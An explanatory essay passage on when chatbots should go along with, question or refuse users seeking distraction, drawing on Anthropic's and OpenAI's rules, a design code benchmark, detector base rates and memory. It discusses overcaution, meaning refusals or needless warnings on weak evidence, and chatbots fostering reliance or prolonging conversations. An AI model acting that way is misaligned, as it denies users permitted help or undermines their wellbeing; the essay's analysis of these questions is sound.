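The task might be an overdue tax return. For six weeks, the chatbot would go along with some participants and decline in one of the five ways with the rest. It would keep the same friendly tone with everyone, so that the researchers could separate the effect of refusing from the effect of coldness. They would check whether participants had done the task and ask about their distress, their use of other apps, and whether they had told anyone else about the problem.

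Researchers would need to follow up the people who quit and count them in their original groups. Otherwise, the refusal groups would contain only people who tolerated being refused, and refusing would look more effective than it was. If the tenant moved his story to an app with fewer safeguards and left his letters in the hall, the first chatbot's records would show only that he had stopped asking for chapters.

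## How do developers draw the line, and can a model find it?

Developers have to decide how a chatbot should answer the tenant without waiting for a trial of refusals. In their published rules, Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models to serve a user's long-term good while respecting the user's choices. Both companies leave much of the judgement to the model, which has to work out on which night a harmless story becomes harmful. Even a fairly accurate detector would probably be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because harmful requests are likely to be a small minority. On plausible figures, a flag would justify asking the user a question but not refusing the request.

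### Anthropic's rules for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that Claude should attend to in a request. Two of them are the person's immediate desires, which are what they want from the conversation, and their final goals, which are the deeper motives behind it. Claude should also meet unstated standards for the reply, respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life, and give weight to their long-term flourishing.

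The tenant's immediate desire is the next chapter. His final goal may be to stop feeling dread, or to finish a story he is proud of. He is entitled to decide how he spends his evening, but his long-term flourishing depends partly on keeping his flat. Anthropic asks Claude to balance these considerations and gives no formula.

The constitution's examples suggest a mild response. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address the stress. By analogy, Claude could say to the tenant that the letters seem worth opening and then tell him the chapter.

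Anthropic has a separate test for reliance on Claude. It considers reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

The mourner would surely endorse her evening of trivia, and the checker would probably not endorse asking the same question twenty times. The test works less well for the drinker because it doesn't specify when he should reflect, and he might endorse his weekend on Saturday but regret it on Monday. The tenant hasn't read the letters, so he could reflect for hours and still approve of the story. Claude would have to rely on the other part of the test and infer that the story is against his interest.

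Anthropic lets Claude provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Claude could therefore keep the drinker company and also ask which friend might look in on him.

Askell and colleagues write that people often see "enabling unhealthy patterns" as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. They deliberately don't say how much of one Claude should risk to avoid the other, because Anthropic generally prefers training judgement to imposing rules. Their example of a bad rule is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model trained to follow it even when it didn't help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person, and behave worse elsewhere too. They accept that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than rule-following. For example, an outsider who read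 the tenant's ninetieth chapter would struggle to say whether Claude had broken its constitution.

A business that builds an app on Claude can also limit what Claude discusses. Anthropic says Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even if a user asks, because a business could have a good reason for it and the potential for harm is low. If a storytelling app had that instruction, Claude might never mention the tenant's letters, however long he subscribed.

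### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT

OpenAI puts its rules in a document called the *Model Spec*. An April 2025 version commits the company to maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda, but should work to understand their goals and give critical feedback.

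OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that bind everyone and a larger set of defaults that apply until a user or developer asks for something else. A user who wants to be insulted for fun can therefore have that, despite a default against abuse. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that makes the user justify the company ethically before helping would violate the Model Spec. ChatGPT presumably shouldn't make the tenant justify his story either.

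OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" in October 2025. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on the change, quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who said the section aims to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. He also called it "root-level", which in OpenAI's terms means users and developers can't override it. If so, the tenant can tell ChatGPT to stop mentioning his letters, but he can't get it to encourage him to drop his friends.

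OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published the same month, explains what the company means by emotional reliance. It gives the example of someone who shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The tenant fits half of this description, because he is neglecting his obligation to read his landlord's letters. But he may have no attachment to ChatGPT and be just as happy with any other program that could continue the story.

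In OpenAI's sample conversation, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it wants to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and asks what makes talking to it easier. The tenant's evenings don't resemble this conversation either, because he has never said anything like that and has only asked who opened the city gates.

OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This would rule out training ChatGPT to keep the tenant playing for its own sake.

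The two companies differ in how far they want a model to act on its own view of what is good. Anthropic wants Claude's help to come from care for the user's overall flourishing. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously, because they would then be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. It also says that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". So Claude seems to have more reason to raise the letters unasked, while ChatGPT seems to have more reason to wait until the tenant mentions them or shows signs of withdrawing from people. In practice, both would probably tell him the chapter.

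These rules are for adults. In December 2025, OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

### Professional advice and the law

Psychologists had some say in a stricter set of rules, the Social AI Design Code. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) based the code in *EUDAIMONIA* on two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists, discussions with safety staff at AI companies, and earlier research. They also worked with lawyers involved in court cases about young users who died by suicide or became sexually involved with chatbots. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with one another, and avoid prolonging a conversation after it stops being useful to the person.

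Each requirement is a default that an informed adult can override, for instance by asking for role-play. The tenant has asked, so his chatbot may speak as a palace guard with a childhood and a bad temper. But the code also requires a chatbot to break character when a user shows signs of dependence, and someone would have to decide whether ninety nights in a row is one. The code's ban on cliffhangers raises a smaller problem, because a person who asks for a serial usually expects them.

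The code and Anthropic's constitution conflict over comfort. Huang and colleagues count it as a violation if a chatbot presents itself as able to comfort a distressed user, because they see this as a step towards replacing other people. Anthropic allows Claude to provide emotional support. If the mourner asked for a kind word instead of a quiz, a comforting reply could follow the constitution and break the code.

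The law requires much less. Besides its provisions on suicide, California's Senate Bill 243, as passed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. The tenant is an adult, so he would not get this reminder. Huang and colleagues also mention bills introduced in New York and Nebraska, which they link to public concern about what artificial friends may do to young people. Lawmakers can write rules about hours or ages fairly easily, but it would be much harder to write one about whether an adult's bedtime story is keeping him from his post.

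### How well graders agree

To find out whether a model follows its rules, someone has to judge its replies. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model replies in conversations about serious mental health problems, emotional reliance and suicide. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

OpenAI's clinicians reached opposite verdicts on roughly a quarter of replies when they saw the same conversation, and some of their agreement on the rest would be expected by chance. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, and two people who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). OpenAI doesn't report how often its clinicians approved replies, so their agreement may have been well above chance or only slightly above it. Either way, a model can't match the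 clinicians' standard more closely than they agree on what it is.

Automated graders can give more favorable results than clinicians do. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated test scored the October 2025 version of GPT-5 at 97%, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from it than from the older GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different earlier models, so the figures needn't match, but *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reasonably argues that a test with a score of 97% is too easy to be informative.

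When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, it also found that its automated grader was more accurate if a person had written a short note for each prompt about what would count as compliance. In one test, a bot that may answer only with a single haiku is asked for three, and the note says that it should still write only one. In the tenant's case, the person writing the note would have to decide whether the right reply was a chapter, a question or both, which is the point in dispute.

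Huang and colleagues turned their design code into a test of 26 models, the newest from September 2026. They gave each model 969 opening messages, some from real users and some that language models had rewritten from real messages, and checked the replies for 3,147 possible violations. Grok 4.7 did best, with violations in 13.8% of checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 19.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 had 28.6%. Across all models, one of the two most common failures was positioning the chatbot as a comforter or a replacement for human company, which occurred in 63% of the relevant checks.

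Letting a model reason for longer made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 violated 30.8% of checks with no extra reasoning and 30.9% with the most. Huang and colleagues conclude that the violations come from what developers train models to do, not from how capable the models are. The choice of rules may also explain some violations, since Claude can break the code by offering support that its constitution permits.

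The test is better at ranking models than at judging individual replies. Three AI judges from different companies put the models in nearly the same order (correlations of at least 0.96), but they often disagreed about what counted as a violation. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of replies for tactics that prolong a conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49.3% of the same replies. Slightly rewording a user's message without changing its meaning reversed the verdict in 22% of comparisons. A developer could use the results to choose between two models, but a model deciding whether a particular reply goes too far needs a more precise judgement than the test provides.

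A second benchmark, *CompanionBench* (2026), compares 28 models as emotional companions and finds that their most common failure was offering warmth in place of substance. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive. Such a model might describe the city gates beautifully but answer a remark about the landlord with only "that sounds so hard".

Neither benchmark shows whether anyone was harmed. Huang and colleagues say they measure behaviour that may precede harm, and that measuring harm would require following users over time. Their longest conversations have only five turns, so the tenant's chatbot could pass every check and still go on to tell him ninety chapters.

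### What a detector can see

To apply the rules, a model also has to recognise the people they are meant for. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate too much emotional reliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. They separately looked for harm connected with the AI, such as distress, dependency or lost confidence.

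Seventy-two conversations contained at least one of the 14 behaviours, but harm appeared in only 12 conversations. So if a system had flagged all 72, at most one in six would have contained visible harm. Some harm may never have come up in the chat, and people who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't.

The team then tested whether three open-weight language models could find the same behaviours. At least one set-up detected 12 of the 14 satisfactorily. No set-up could detect the other two, which were returning compulsively to the AI and saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people. Annotators had found only one example of the first and five of the second, too few to test the models well. Even so, these two behaviours would be among those that matter most if the tenant's story were taking over his life. Nguyen and colleagues think detecting compulsive use will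 probably require evidence from usage records and from users themselves.

The study would have excluded the tenant. The researchers removed 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, because what a character says needn't reflect how the user feels. This was sensible for their purpose, but we can learn little from the results about people who escape through fiction. The histories were also short, covering a median of about a tenth of a day among participants whose chats had usable dates.

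### A million requests for distraction

Suppose a company receives a million requests for distraction, and 2% of them belong to a harmful pattern like the tenant's. Its detector catches 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 16,000 harmful requests and 49,000 others. These figures are invented, but a real detector would face the same problem.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
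|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a harmful pattern | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 65,000 requests and is right about 16,000 of them, or roughly 25%. It wrongly flags only 5% of harmless requests, but those are 49 times as common as the ones it is meant to catch. OpenAI makes the same point about its own monitoring, comparing it to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

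A detector can therefore look much better in a study than it would in use. Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs on sets in which one in five examples was positive, and they warn that the results don't carry over to ordinary conversations. If one in five requests were harmful, about 80% of the requests flagged by the invented detector would be harmful. If harmful requests were as rare as OpenAI estimated emotional reliance to be, at 0.15% of users in a given week, about 2% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

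Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the harmful requests the detector misses. If it caught every harmful request but still wrongly flagged 5% of the others, 29% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught only 80% of harmful requests but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, 62% of its flags would be correct.

### How sure a chatbot should be

Whether 25% is enough depends on what the chatbot does next. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged request is part of a harmful pattern. Let *B* be the benefit of stepping in if it is, and *C* the cost of stepping in if it isn't, both compared with simply going along. On average, stepping in gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when:

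*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose the model asks a short question, such as whether there is anything the tenant needs to deal with first. If the question does 5 units of good when the pattern is harmful and 1 unit of harm when it isn't, asking does more good than harm on average whenever the chance of a harmful pattern is above 1/6, or about 17%. A 25% chance therefore justifies asking. Across the 65,000 flagged requests, the questions would do 80,000 units of good and 49,000 of harm.

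A refusal might do more good when it is right, say 8 units, but it also does more harm when it is wrong, say 6. It is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds 6/14, or about 43%, so a 25% chance isn't enough. Refusing all the flagged requests would do 128,000 units of good and 294,000 of harm. Most of the harm would fall on people like the mourner, who only wanted a quiz.

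A chatbot that is more than 43% sure still shouldn't necessarily refuse, because the formula only compares refusing with going along. With the same figures, refusing does better than asking the user a question only when *p* is above 62.5%. The improved detector that was right 62% of the time would fall just short of that threshold.

The result depends heavily on *B* and *C*, which nobody has measured. The benefit of 8 units is based on the assumption that refusing often gets people to open their letters, and there is no good evidence that it does. If the true benefit were 2, the threshold would rise to 75%. If a refusal did no good, no degree of certainty would justify it. If the tenth unwanted question in a fortnight does 3 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for asking rises to 37.5%, and the chatbot should stop asking.

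A well-meant suggestion can also hurt someone even when the concern behind it is justified. A companion encouraged one of Nguyen and colleagues' participants to see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. Her case shows why *B* is an average that includes some bad outcomes, though it doesn't show that the suggestion was wrong.

People with different ideas of a good life will also choose different values. Someone who thinks a night of escape is worth little will set *C* low and step in often, while someone who thinks how adults spend their evenings is nobody else's business will set it high. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a more intrusive response should require stronger evidence, which follows from the formula if *C* rises faster than the benefit. They also want users and relevant experts to help set the thresholds, and they think automated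 detection alone should never justify a high-stakes intervention.

### What memory adds

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can do better than one that judges each request alone. The hypothetical detector flags 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so one flag multiplies the odds of harm by 16. The odds start at 2 to 98, which gives the 25% figure after one flag. If a second flag the next night were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 16 again and raise the probability to about 84%, enough for a refusal on the figures above.

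But the second flag probably isn't independent of the first. Suppose a user plays a story every night and likes to joke about her unpaid bills, all of which she has paid. Whatever caused a false flag on Monday will still be present on Tuesday. If a harmless user who has been flagged once has a 50% chance of being flagged the next night, and a harmful case has a 90% chance, the second flag raises the probability of harm only to about 37%, which still isn't enough for a refusal. Ninety nights of the same weak evidence may therefore be much less informative than they seem.

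The model would learn more from remembering what the tenant did about the letters. Opening three on Saturday would be strong evidence against a harmful pattern, while twice promising to open one and not doing it would be evidence for such a pattern.

Some supposed signs of dependence are too weak to be useful. When Anthropic gave Claude a memory in October 2025, it instructed the model to watch for "dependency indicators". *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports that these included remarks as mild as "talking to you helps", and objects that people with a real problem are unlikely to put it that way. If contented users say it as often as dependent ones, the remark isn't evidence of dependence, and a chatbot that becomes distant in response only punishes users for expressing gratitude.

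Memory also doesn't reveal a user's motives. Nguyen and colleagues say they can't infer a user's psychological state from transcripts, and Askell and colleagues warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. Asking the tenant why he plays is easier than guessing, and his answer is better evidence than another flag.

A developer can find out more about users when its chatbot remembers more. To recognise the tenant's pattern, the chatbot would need a record of when he plays, what he owes and what he is afraid of. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such monitoring could become surveillance, especially if a company kept the results as a lasting profile or used them to increase engagement. A company could use a list of people who can't stop playing a story to protect them, but also to decide whom to charge more. Nguyen and colleagues recommend being open about the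 monitoring, giving users control over it and collecting as little data as possible.

*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports that Claude's memory had some of these protections. Users could read and edit what it stored, and deleting a chat removed what Claude had learned from it. Claude was meant to ignore sensitive personal details unless the user asked it to use them or it needed them to answer safely. These limits protect privacy, but they may also keep Claude from noticing a pattern, since the tenant could delete every conversation in which he mentioned the letters.

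A chatbot needs far less information to follow an agreement with the user. If the tenant asks it to bring up the letters on Saturday, it only has to store that request, and nobody has to estimate how likely it is that he is avoiding them.
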